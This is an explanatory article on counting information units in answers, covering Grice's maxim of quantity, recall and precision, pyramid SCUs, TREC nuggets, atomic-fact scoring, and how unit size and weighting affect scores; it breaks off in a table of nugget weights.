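# Counting required, surplus and repeated information in answers: pyramids, nuggets and atomic facts

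## What it means to count the information in an answer

Content-unit evaluation is a way of judging a written answer by the pieces of information in it. An evaluator breaks text into units roughly the size of a single fact, decides which of them a good answer needs, and counts how many of those the answer contains. Researchers developed the approach in the early 2000s, largely around evaluation campaigns organised by the US standards institute NIST, namely TREC for search and question answering and DUC for summarization. At first people had to do all the reading. Language models can now do much of it, and researchers use unit counts to assess the long answers that other language models write.

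Unlike word counting, unit counting is meant to measure how much an answer tells its reader, and so to show whether it gives enough information or too much. This requires defining "enough" and "too much", and a common definition comes from the philosophy of language.

### Grice's maxim of quantity

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that conversation is normally cooperative, and set out maxims that cooperative speakers follow, grouped under Quantity, Quality (say what is true), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear). The maxim of quantity has two parts: speakers should be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more informative. Grice compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, not two or six. Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025), in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, give an example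 from conversation. If a friend asks what you had for lunch, "I had something edible" gives too little information, while saying you had chicken soup and adding a remark about the small silver spoon gives too much.

Grice was unsure about the second half of his maxim of Quantity, which tells speakers not to give more information than is required. He thought that saying too much might only waste time, but also that extra information can raise side issues and lead hearers to look for a point that isn't there. He suspected that the maxim of relevance already covered this, since information beyond what the exchange requires is usually irrelevant to it. He put "be brief" under Manner, which concerns how people say things, so wordiness and over-informativeness are different faults in his scheme.

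For an evaluator, the first half of the maxim becomes sufficiency, which is how far an answer contains the information the question requires. The second half becomes surplus, which is distinct information in the answer that the question did not require. Repetition fits neither half well. Saying something twice is no more informative than saying it once, so strictly it breaks only the rule about brevity. Readers still have to read the repeat, though, so it makes sense to track it separately as redundancy, which is information the same answer has already given.

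Researchers often use "redundant" for both surplus and repeated information. For example, Askari and colleagues' test items for "avoid redundant information" include the reply "My best friend is Peter. He wears clothes." The detail about clothes is surplus, but it doesn't repeat anything.

Unlike screws of the same size, facts aren't interchangeable, so an answer can contain the right number of facts but the wrong ones. An evaluator therefore has to check the answer against a list of particular facts, not just compare the total with a target. Somebody has to draw up that list with the purpose of the question in mind.

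### Why length measures none of the three

Someone might ask when they can visit the town library on Saturday and whether they need a card. A good reply might be "The library is open on Saturdays from 10 to 4. You do not need a card to enter." The reply "The library is a much-loved building in the centre of our town and has stood there since 1911" has the same number of words, 18, but answers neither question. Printing the good reply three times triples its length but adds no information.

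In real answers too, a longer text doesn't always contain more information. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators break machine-written biographies into single facts. Biographies from PerplexityAI, a search engine with a language model attached, averaged more facts than ChatGPT's (40.8 against 34.7) in slightly fewer words (151.0 against 154.5). Annotators also marked a larger share of PerplexityAI's facts as irrelevant, about 16% compared with about 10% of ChatGPT's, excluding the prompts that each system declined.

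Length is a poor guide to sufficiency too. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a long answer to the question of how many planets the solar system has. The answer lists the planets but never gives the number. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) compared models on prompts that call for long factual answers, using a reference list of facts for each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 8.1 claims per listed fact and GPT-4o mini made 5.2, but their coverage of the list was similar, at 44.4% and 42.6%. The paper concludes that longer answers are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for better factuality.

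VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, tested whether message length can stand in for Grice's maxim. In their task, three language-model "directors" each see one side of a toy-block structure and tell a "builder" model what to place. Across the pairings of models, the correlation between message length and the correctness of the resulting move was close to zero, from about −0.09 to +0.13. Long messages from one model did lead the weaker builder to make mistakes. But when a short instruction failed, it was usually because it left out something the builder needed, and the researchers take this as evidence that being too brief "is not a matter of length alone". Their task involved instructing a builder, which is different from answering a question.

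An answer can include unnecessary material and still omit required information. In *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 engineers compared language-model answers with the accepted human answers to 363 questions about chip-design code. They flagged 69.1% of the model answers for needless background or summaries, and 65.7% as redundant, a label that also covered alternative solutions and off-topic material. Yet 49.0% did not fully cover the accepted answer. Since 69.1% and 49.0% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the model answers must have been incomplete while also containing needless background or summaries. The engineers knew which answer came from a model, which may have biased their judgments, and an accepted answer is not always the only good one. Even allowing generously for both limitations, length alone could not describe such answers, because shortening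 them would not supply the missing information.

There are other remedies besides counting units. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a language model can compress an answer, partly by summarising it and partly by deleting words while preserving the meaning. This detects padding and repetition without a reference answer, but without one it can't detect omissions. For example, "The library opens at 10" barely compresses, yet the visitor still doesn't know when it closes. The audit in *Not What, But How* (2026) uses a language model to judge, yes or no, whether a response satisfies the maxim of quantity. It treats length as a description of a text and quantity as a norm that the text may or may not meet, which seems right. But a "no" could mean either that information is missing or that there is unnecessary detail.

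### Recall, precision and the F-measure

Keeping omission and excess apart takes two numbers, and evaluators borrowed them from research on search engines. In Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, a page from a textbook on information retrieval, recall is the fraction of the relevant documents that a search returns, and precision is the fraction of the returned documents that are relevant. Put facts in place of documents and both definitions carry over. Let K be the set of units that the question requires and A the set of distinct units in the answer. Then

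R = |A ∩ K| / |K|

P = |A ∩ K| / |A|

where |K| is the number of units in K, and A ∩ K contains the units that are in both sets. Recall (R) measures sufficiency, and another name for it is coverage. Precision (P) falls as surplus grows. Redundancy affects neither, because a set holds each member only once. It shows up only if the evaluator counts every statement in the answer for the bottom of the precision fraction, repeats included, while crediting each required unit once at the top.

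Recall on its own is easy to game. A search engine that returns every document has perfect recall, and an answer that recites an encyclopedia would do nearly as well. The usual fix is to combine the two numbers in the F-measure, a weighted harmonic mean:

F = (β² + 1) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The parameter β sets how much more the evaluator cares about recall than about precision in F, their weighted harmonic mean. At β = 1 they count equally. At β = 0, F equals precision, and as β grows, F approaches recall. With recall at 0.8 and precision at 0.4, F is 0.53 for β = 1 and 0.77 for β = 5. The second figure is close to recall because the weights depend on β squared, so precision gets a weight of only 1/26. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of two very unequal numbers. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, returning every document gives an ordinary average of just over 50%, but an F of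 0.02% at β = 1.

*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the measure's formula to a 1979 book by van Rijsbergen and its name to a 1992 evaluation campaign, where someone apparently mistook it for a different function called F in the same book. The review finds little theoretical justification for the harmonic mean and points out that F does not represent any quantity in the world. At β = 1, an answer with recall 0.8 and precision 0.4 gets the same F as one with recall 0.4 and precision 0.8, even though the first includes too much and the second omits most of the required information. Judging an answer therefore requires looking at precision and recall separately.

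### Four steps and three families

All the unit-counting methods can be laid out as four steps, though some leave one out:

1. Cut a text into content units.
2. Mark which units a good answer requires, or how much each one matters.
3. Match: decide which units a given answer expresses.
4. Turn the matches into a score.

The first two steps usually produce an answer key, the list of units evaluators use to score every answer to the same question. Answers are matched to units by meaning, so an answer that gives the hours as "from 10 to 4" expresses the unit "closes at 4" even without the word "closes".

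Breaking the judgment up like this seems to help people agree. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees describes a pilot in which two assessors judged the output of eight systems on 25 questions. They first gave overall marks out of ten for content and organisation. Each assessor's marks ranked the systems in a clearly different order, mostly because the two read "organisation" differently. When they counted facts against a list, their rankings differed only in the order of two systems with nearly equal scores. The pilot was small, but it helped to establish the method.

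The methods fall into three families. Nenkova and Passonneau published the pyramid method in 2004, and *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes it more fully. Several people write model summaries of the same documents. Annotators then identify the meanings in those summaries as summary content units (SCUs), each at most a clause long. Each SCU's weight is the number of model summaries that contain it.

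TREC began using nugget scoring in 2003, after a pilot that Voorhees ran on definition questions such as "What is mold?". A nugget is a fact for which an assessor can decide, yes or no, whether an answer contains it. A good answer must include the vital nuggets, while okay nuggets are worthwhile but not required.

The best-known form of atomic-fact scoring is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model or a person splits the answer into short statements of one fact each, and the score is the percentage of these statements that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports.

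All three are still in use or have close descendants. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) automated nugget scoring with language models for a 2024 TREC task, keeping the vital and okay labels. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes each nugget as a question with its acceptable answers, so "305 feet" and "93 meters" can both satisfy a nugget about the height of the Statue of Liberty.

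The families differ most in where their units come from. Pyramid and nugget evaluators take them from references, which are human summaries for pyramids and a pool of material about the question for nuggets. Voorhees's pool included the systems' own responses, while the pool used by Pradeep and colleagues consists of relevant documents. Atomic-fact evaluators take their units from the answer itself. Wanner and colleagues describe this as a contrast between units that belong to a question and units that belong to a response.

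This choice largely determines which faults an evaluator can find. A list made from the answer leaves out any fact the answer omits, so a plain atomic-fact score can't measure sufficiency. A reference list can't measure surplus, which is by definition absent from it. Voorhees's assessors found it unworkable to list everything an answer contained, so she used the answer's length in characters as a rough substitute. In principle, an evaluator who wants both measures needs both lists. Jafari and colleagues build both, but like Min and colleagues they use "precision" for the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, so a supported claim counts in the answer's favor even if the question didn't call for it.

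### The library example

Suppose the answer key for the library question contains five nuggets. Three are vital: the library opens at 10 on Saturday, it closes at 4, and nobody needs a card to enter. Two are okay: visitors need a card to borrow, and cards are free to residents.

Answer A is the 18-word reply already quoted. Answer B gives all three vital nuggets, one of the okay nuggets and four true facts not in the key. Answer C states each vital nugget three times and contains nothing else. Lengths are in characters without spaces, the unit Voorhees used.

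| Answer | Vital nuggets | Okay nuggets | True facts outside the key | Repeated statements | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 500 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 240 |

All three answers give the visitor the information the question required, although B is about eight times as long as A and C about four times. Most of B's extra length is additional information, and all of C's is repetition.

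## How text is cut into units, and how large a unit should be

The answer key for the library question lists "opens at 10" and "closes at 4" as separate nuggets. It could just as well list "open from 10 to 4" as one, which would leave two vital nuggets instead of three. The number of units is the denominator of coverage, so every method needs a way to decide where one unit ends and the next begins.

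In DUC evaluations until 2004, software cut one human summary into "elementary discourse units", some as short as a noun phrase and others as long as a sentence with several clauses. NIST's assessors then rated how much of each unit a system's summary expressed, and they reported that it was hard to tell when a unit matched. Van Halteren and Teufel, in *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, cite an analysis of these ratings which found that when assessors judged the same pair of texts twice, they agreed with their own earlier judgment only 82% of the time.

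### Summary content units

Pyramid annotators find units by comparing texts with one another. Nenkova and colleagues use the example of six human-written summaries of news about Jose Ignacio Lopez, an executive who left General Motors (GM) for Volkswagen (VW). One summary has "He left GM for VW in March 1993", and another has "Lopez and seven other GM executives moved to VW overnight". The annotator lines up the similar sentences and finds the stretches of words in them that share a meaning, which are called the unit's contributors. All six sentences contain a contributor meaning that Lopez left GM for VW, so this becomes one SCU. Three of them also give the date, which becomes another.

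The annotator then gives each SCU a label in ordinary words. The label for the date is a full sentence, "Lopez changes employers in March 1993", because its contributors are bare phrases such as "in March, 1993" that mean little out of context. Writing a label also makes the annotator decide exactly what the contributors share. Only one of the three writers gave the day, 16 March, so the label omits it.

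When information appears in only one summary, annotators have nothing to compare it with, so they treat each clause as one SCU. Units in the same pyramid therefore differ in size. Nenkova and colleagues observe that SCUs shared by many writers usually have shorter contributors and are closer to single facts than those at the bottom of the pyramid. Six pyramids from the 2005 DUC evaluation held between 88 and 171 SCUs each, and annotators had to check every 250-word system summary against the whole list.

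Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues report in *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference* that the organisers revised their guidelines for 2006. A large SCU is awkward when a new summary expresses only part of it, but small SCUs make the list longer and harder to search. As a compromise, the organisers asked annotators to split SCUs of weight 2 to 4 under certain conditions. In pyramids built from four summaries, these are the SCUs that at least two writers mentioned. Annotators were to merge SCUs of weight 1 with others where they could, and otherwise keep each to about one simple clause with a subject, verb and object.

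One 2006 SCU is labeled "The Concorde crossed the Atlantic in less than 4 hours". Two of its four contributors give the time as about three and a half hours. An annotator could have split the crossing, the four-hour limit and the more exact time into three units, but all four writers expressed the content of the label, so it works as one. The 2006 evaluation found many more significant differences between systems than the 2005 evaluation. Passonneau and colleagues attribute this to both better systems and better procedures, but their data cannot separate the two.

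### Nuggets as statements and as questions

Voorhees's yes-or-no test limits how large a nugget can be. If "open from 10 to 4" is one nugget and an answer gives only the opening time, the assessor will want to say "half", which suggests the nugget needs splitting. The test sets no lower limit, since an assessor can also say yes or no to "the library closes" or "the library has opening hours".

Whether a nugget passes also depends on the systems' answers. If every system gives both times or neither, the merged nugget causes no problem. Nenkova and colleagues similarly describe nuggets as atomic, in theory, with respect to the systems' answers, but they add that in practice assessors have a lot of freedom in identifying nuggets.

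Recent evaluations of long reports often use questions as nuggets. Dietz and Yang, in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, distinguish questions that come with known good answers from open-ended questions, where any reasonable answer counts. The official scoring in their shared task uses known answers and keeps the yes-or-no check, which a language model performs. Their own system uses open-ended questions and has a language model grade each answer from 0 to 5. On this scale, a reply that gives only the library's opening time could earn a middling grade for "When can I visit on Saturday?" without anyone splitting the question. The drawback is that the grader must decide, case by case, how much credit to give for half of the information.

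Units written as questions can also vary in size. In the DoGMaTiQ pipeline, Li and colleagues have a language model write one to six question-and-answer pairs for each source document, each pair covering a single fact. After merging questions that paraphrase one another, the model marks each question OR if any one of its listed answers is enough, or AND if a report must give them all. "What are the library's Saturday hours?" with the answers "from 10" AND "until 4" is then one unit that requires two facts. If each fact had its own question, they would count as two units.

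### Atomic facts

Atomic-fact evaluators usually use a language model to split text into facts. In FActScore, a program divides the text into sentences and gives the model each sentence with the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". The model also sees eight worked examples, seven fixed and one chosen to resemble the sentence. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found that the examples seem to influence the choice of unit more than the instruction does. They kept the examples but used another researcher's instruction, which asked the model to split the sentence as much as possible. For a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, the output was identical.

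The paper illustrates three errors a model can make when splitting a sentence into claims. Its example, "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic", makes four claims, three about occupations and one about nationality. A model might list only that he was a mathematician, omitting the other three claims. It might add that he was a dancer, which isn't in the sentence. Or it might leave "philosopher and food critic" together, so a checker can't mark one half true and the other false.

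Each fact also has to make sense without the text around it. Nobody can check "It closes at 4" without knowing what "it" is, so the model or annotator rewrites the sentence as "The town library closes at 4 on Saturdays". *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) requires each claim to be independent of context, indivisible, informative enough to match the original unambiguously, and worth verifying. The annotators could see the question and neighbouring sentences while replacing pronouns, and they skipped opinions and instructions. They obtained 4,956 claims from 500 Chinese answers, almost exactly two per factual sentence.

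Language models of the time reproduced these lists poorly. Given three examples, the best reached an F-measure of about 44%, even when near-identical wording counted as a match. Training one small model on 350 of the annotated answers raised its score from 44% to about 64%. The models therefore seem to have scored low more because they were unfamiliar with this particular convention for splitting sentences than because they couldn't split them.

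A unit rewritten to stand alone may still contain more than one fact. "The town library closes at 4 on Saturdays" stands alone, but it also tells the reader that the library opens on Saturdays, which a strict annotator might list separately. Wanner and colleagues found that models often build facts up in steps, each repeating the last and adding a detail, so that one error can make several facts false. Rewriting can also hide an error. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, describes a case where a text gives a false date of birth and the model writes the correct one when it extracts the fact. The checker then marks the fact as true, and the text gets credit for a date it got wrong.

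### Attempts to define the unit formally

The oldest definition here may also be the most principled. Van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries of a BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn and divided them into factoids. Two pieces of information are separate factoids only if some summary in the collection contains one without the other. "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five factoids: someone arrested a suspect, the police did it, and the suspect is white, Dutch and male. If no summary had separated "Dutch" from "male", the two would have formed one factoid.

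Factoids can therefore be any size. A whole sentence about Fortuyn's wish to become prime minister is one factoid, while the word "gunman" contains two: that the attacker was male and that he used a gun. Under this rule, "open from 10 to 4" is one unit until an answer gives only one of the times.

The drawback is that the list is never finished. Single summaries contained between 32 and 55 factoids, the whole collection contained 256, and the number was still rising as the researchers added summaries. In *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, a follow-up with a second text, Teufel and van Halteren attribute the growth about equally to new information and to splitting existing factoids. Because of this splitting, a new summary can change the number of units in all the earlier ones.

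The follow-up also measured agreement between two annotators using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Given a finished list, the annotators agreed closely on which factoids each summary contained, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.87 for the two texts. When they drew up the list for one text independently, kappa was 0.70, rising to 0.81 after each had corrected slips of attention. In one disagreement, one annotator treated Iraq's promise to leave Kuwait "soon" or "when the situation stabilises" as one factoid, and the other treated it as two. These results suggest that people agree better on what a text contains than on how to divide it into factoids.

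Later researchers looked for rules that don't depend on a collection of texts. Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, introduced atomic content units (ACUs), which an annotator writes from a single reference summary. The annotator stops splitting when another split wouldn't make the matching less ambiguous. This rule is close to the yes-or-no test for nuggets. The protocol worked on a large scale, with 22,000 annotations of summaries from 28 systems. The data table in *PreSumm* (2025) lists about 17,200 ACUs for 1,500 news articles, or 11 to 12 per reference summary. But Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition of the unit may be impossible.

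Grammar offers a firmer rule. Lite3Pyramid (Zhang and Bansal, 2021) uses a semantic role labeller, a program that identifies who did what to whom in a sentence, to turn each verb and its participants into a triplet phrased as a short sentence. This needs no human judgment, but triplets represent single facts badly when a long sentence has many modifiers. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) automated the task by training a language model on human-written ACUs, so the model learned the annotators' habits instead of a grammatical rule.

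*QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) kept the grammatical rule but made the units smaller. For each predicate in a reference summary, usually a verb, an annotator writes questions and answers that each link the predicate to one participant or circumstance. Suppose the reference includes the fact that a British firm developed a malaria vaccine, but a system's summary mentions only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop. The ACU "British firm developed the vaccine" gets no credit. QAPyramid gives credit for the question of what was developed, but not for who developed it. Such partial matches occurred in 21% of cases. The method produces about 17 units per summary, compared with 11 ACUs.

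Crowd workers could write these questions without linguistic training, and two checkers agreed on their validity 90.7% of the time. But about 10% of the data contained duplicate questions, and the researchers had to write questions by hand for about ten summaries, mainly because some sentences had no verb.

Smaller or stricter units have not made matching more consistent. Agreement on whether a summary contains a unit, measured on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.74 for QAPyramid and 0.75 for ACUs. Two other pyramid-style studies reported 0.73 and 0.66. The figures come from different data sets, so the small differences mean little. Defining units by grammar mainly helps annotators write the list of units, the step where the factoid annotators had most trouble agreeing.

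### What a different cut does to the score

Suppose two visitors ask the library question and each gets an incomplete reply. One is told "It opens at 10 on Saturdays", and the other is told "You do not need a card to enter". The coverage of each reply depends on how finely the key divides the opening hours.

| Vital nuggets in the key | "It opens at 10 on Saturdays" | "You do not need a card to enter" |
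|---|---|---|
| Two: open Saturday 10 to 4; no card | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Three: opens Saturday at 10; closes at 4; no card | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Four: open on Saturdays; opens at 10; closes at 4; no card | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The reply about the card wins with the coarse key, ties with the middle one and loses with the fine one, though neither reply has changed. Splitting a piece of information gives it more weight in the score, so an evaluator who divides the hours into three units makes them count three times as much as the card, perhaps without noticing.

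Wanner and colleagues measured how the method of extracting facts affects scores on real text. They took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models and computed FActScore (the share of facts that a source supports) with different extraction methods. For the same texts, the average ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. The models date from 2023 or earlier and are long out of date, but that matters less here because the comparison is between extraction methods.

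Most of that range comes from one poor method, which cut sentences with a grammatical parser and then had a language model tidy the results. One result was "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Only 86% of the method's facts followed from the original sentence. When a language model cut the sentences itself, the averages stayed between 33.0% and 35.3%.

The number of facts varied far more than the scores. The coarsest method found 20.2 per biography. The finest, which Wanner and colleagues based on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, found 43.5, because it requires every fact to state a property of one thing or a relation between two. Both methods gave an average score of 33.0%. A percentage can stay the same while the count doubles, provided that true and false statements are split at about the same rate. So a claim that a biography "contains 40 facts" means little unless it names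 the method used to count them.

### Judging the cut itself

To judge which way of cutting text is best, Wanner and colleagues propose DecompScore, the average number of extracted facts per text that the original sentence supports. Their Russell-inspired method scored 42.3, the original FActScore method about 32 and the coarsest method 20.0. They also recommend discarding any fact that the original sentence doesn't support, so that the extracting model's errors don't count against the text.

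DecompScore assumes that more facts are better as long as they are faithful. Huang objects that a model could earn a high score by paraphrasing the same fact repeatedly. DecMetrics replaces the single number with three:

- Completeness is the probability, as a trained model estimates it, that the extracted claims together support the whole original text.
- Correctness is the share of extracted claims that the original text supports.
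- Semantic entropy measures variety. A model groups claims when one implies another, and the score is −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of claims in group C.

Three paraphrases of "opens at 10" form one group and have an entropy of 0. The three vital library nuggets form three groups and have an entropy of log 3, or about 1.10. If the hours count as a single nugget, there are two groups and the entropy falls to 0.69. The measure therefore solves the paraphrase problem, but it is still higher when the same text is cut more finely, and it provides no basis for stopping at three nuggets instead of four.

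Huang used the three measures as rewards to train a small model, which reached 93.7% completeness and 99.0% correctness on a benchmark built for the purpose. All seven fact-checking programs tested were less accurate with the model's claims than with the undivided text, some only slightly, and the best fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. Huang blames the rule for combining results, which rejected a text if any one of its claims lacked support. That is plausible, since more claims mean more chances to fail, but it also means that a decomposition can score well on these measures without improving fact-checking.

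### Which comparisons survive

Some comparisons come out the same however an evaluator divides the text. An answer that contains the whole key always has full coverage, and an answer that contains everything another does and more can't have lower coverage. The result can depend on the division when each answer has something the other lacks, as with the two library replies.

Averages over many texts are also fairly safe. Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, tested whether carefully written SCUs do better than units that are easier to produce. They cut reference summaries into SCUs, triplets, whole sentences, units written by GPT-4, and random runs of three to five words. For every type of unit, the same model then estimated which units each system's summary contained. The table shows how closely the scores correlated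 with human pyramid scores on three data sets, first for comparing systems and then for comparing individual summaries of the same material.

| Unit | Systems: RealSumm | Systems: PyrXSum | Systems: TAC09 | Summaries: RealSumm | Summaries: PyrXSum | Summaries: TAC09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCUs | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 units | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
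| Triplets | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Sentences | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Random word runs | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Almost any unit works for comparing systems, and even random pieces of text reach 0.90 or more. The choice matters for single summaries, especially in PyrXSum, where a reference has about two sentences and five SCUs. In TAC09, the references for a topic have about 27 sentences and 32 SCUs, so sentences and SCUs divide the text almost equally finely and, as expected, perform alike.

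The SCUs' lead is probably somewhat inflated because, as Nawrath and colleagues acknowledge, the human scores used as the standard came from SCUs and the matching model had trained on SCUs. Still, the lead is large on short summaries, and many answers to questions are short.

On the same 50 articles, five summarization systems scored between 0.35 and 0.43 with ACUs and between 0.46 and 0.56 with QAPyramid's smaller units. Every score rose by at least 0.10, but no system overtook another. Three pairs of systems were tied under one method and not the other. ACU scores from one study are therefore not comparable with QAPyramid scores from another.

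The biographies suggest how large a model's lead must be to hold up when the text is cut differently. The four lowest-scoring models kept the same order under every method Wanner and colleagues tried, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT stayed first and second whenever a language model did the cutting. But Alpaca 65B led InstructGPT by 3.9 points under the finest method and trailed it by 0.4 under the coarsest. Ranking models by their number of facts gave the same top nine, in the same order, under both of these methods, even though the average count for GPT-4's biographies fell from 77.7 under the finest to 36.2 under the coarsest.

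Replacing the whole list of units changes system rankings more, because the new list may select different information as well as divide it differently. Li and colleagues ranked systems using their automatic nuggets and again using human-written ones, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.734. If there are no ties, about 13% of system pairs are ordered differently by the two rankings.

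Surplus is harder to count consistently than coverage. Annotators score coverage against the same list for every answer, so a questionable cut affects all answers alike. Surplus isn't on the list, so annotators have to divide it anew in each answer. Answer B to the library question had three vital nuggets, one okay nugget and four other facts, so its precision was 3/8, or 38%. If an annotator splits each of those four facts in two, precision drops to 3/12, or 25%. In 2005, many DUC annotators were unsure how to divide material that matched nothing in the pyramid, and for 2006 Passonneau and colleagues stopped asking them to count it.

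## How a unit comes to count as required

Splitting the library's opening hours into three units made them count three times as much as the card, but that was a side effect. Methods with an answer key usually also have a deliberate way to decide which units matter more. Pyramid annotators infer importance from what several writers chose to include. Nugget evaluators at first relied on a single assessor's judgment, later on several assessors, and now often on a language model. When an evaluator marks more units as required, fewer answers count as sufficient.

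### Counting the writers who included it

In the Lopez example, the SCU for the move from GM to VW has weight 6, because all six model summaries contain it, and the one for the date has weight 3. Each writer summarises the same documents within a word limit. Nenkova and colleagues treat what the writers include as evidence of what matters, rather than asking them directly, and note that this assumes the writers are equally capable and good at summarising.

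Sorting SCUs by weight produces the pyramid, with a few units at the top that every writer mentioned and many at the bottom that only one did. An ideal summary uses nothing from one tier until it has used everything in the tiers above. If the top tier has two SCUs and the next has four, an ideal summary of four SCUs contains both of the top ones and any two of the others, so six different combinations are equally ideal. There is no fixed line between required and optional units, because how far down the pyramid a summary should reach depends on how many units it has room for. An evaluator therefore has to set a size before deciding whether anything is missing.

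Weights from only a few writers are unreliable. Nenkova and colleagues collected ten 100-word summaries for each of three sets of about ten news articles. They compared pairs of summaries using pyramids of different sizes and checked whether each comparison gave the same result as a pyramid built from nine model summaries. They treated scores within 0.06 of each other as equal, because two annotators' scores for the same summary differ by about that much.

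| Model summaries | Equal pair judged different | Different pair judged equal | Order reversed | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With one model summary, a test summary could score anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on who wrote the model. Reversals disappear with four model summaries, and with five, most of the remaining error is failure to detect real differences. Nenkova and colleagues conclude that four or five summaries are a good compromise between effort and stability. Their figures probably overstate the reliability of the larger pyramids a little. The nine-summary pyramid used as the standard drew on the same small pool of writers, so a smaller pyramid was bound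 to approach it as it grew.

Teufel and van Halteren, who worked with factoids, concluded from a much stricter test that 20 to 30 summaries were necessary. They drew repeated samples of summaries from their pool, ranked the texts using each sample, and required the rankings to have an average correlation above 0.95, however small the differences in score. Nenkova and colleagues illustrate the effect of this test with six invented systems. One pyramid gives them scores of 0.69, 0.68 and so on down to 0.64, and another gives the same scores in the opposite order. The rank correlation is −1, the worst possible, but no two scores are more than 0.05 apart, so all six systems are tied both times under the 0.06 rule. About five writers are therefore enough to tell clearly different summaries apart, but putting nearly equal ones in an exact order takes many more.

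### One assessor's vital and okay labels

Counting occurrences can't show which TREC nuggets are required, because the nugget list comes largely from the systems' own answers. As Nenkova and colleagues point out, a fact's appearance in a system's output is no evidence that a person would consider it important. So the assessor who writes the list also labels each nugget vital or okay. In *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track*, Dang, Lin and Kelly describe okay nuggets as "don't care" conditions.

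Only vital nuggets count towards recall, so scoring is almost all-or-nothing when a question has few of them. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, found that 21 of the 75 questions in TREC 2005 had only one or two vital nuggets. For a question about the F16 fighter plane, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974. An answer that left this out would score zero, even if it explained who makes the plane, who flies it and what it is for.

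Zero scores were very common. Lin and Demner-Fushman took the median score for each question across all submitted runs, a run being one system's full set of answers. The median was zero for 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. At least half the runs got no credit on each of those questions, so their scores didn't separate the poor answers from the slightly better ones.

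Weak systems could also explain the median scores of zero. To test the effect of the labels, Lin and Demner-Fushman asked nine more people to label the same nuggets, then rescored the same answers with each person's labels. The number of questions from 2005 with a median score of zero ranged from 35 to 58. System rankings changed less. Their Kendall correlations with the official rankings averaged 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the year, so about 4% to 6% of system pairs changed places. One assessor's labels therefore seem adequate for comparing systems over many questions, but they are weak evidence that a particular answer is insufficient.

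### Several assessors and the nugget pyramid

Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed borrowing the pyramid's weights. The nugget list stays as the first assessor wrote it, but several people label each nugget vital or okay, and its weight is the number who chose vital. Dividing by the highest weight for the question puts all the weights between 0 and 1. Recall becomes

R = Σ(m ∈ A) w_m / Σ(n ∈ V) w_n

where A is the set of key nuggets that the answer matches, V is the set of all nuggets in the key, and w is a nugget's weight. The original scheme is the special case in which every vital nugget has weight 1 and every okay nugget has weight 0. The division by the highest weight makes the numbers easier to read, but it cancels out of R.

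The table gives the weights from ten assessors for nuggets about AARP, an American organisation for older people.

| Nugget | Original label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest organisation for seniors | vital | 1.0 |
| Members must be 50 or older | vital | 0.9 |
| Over 30 million members | vital | 0.8 |
| Largest organisation with paying members | vital | 0.7 |
| Volunteers do most of the work | okay | 0.2 |
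| Spends a lot on research and education | okay | 0.1 |
| Gets millions for product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
| Gets millions from product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
| Shortened its name to appeal to boomers | okay | 0.0 |

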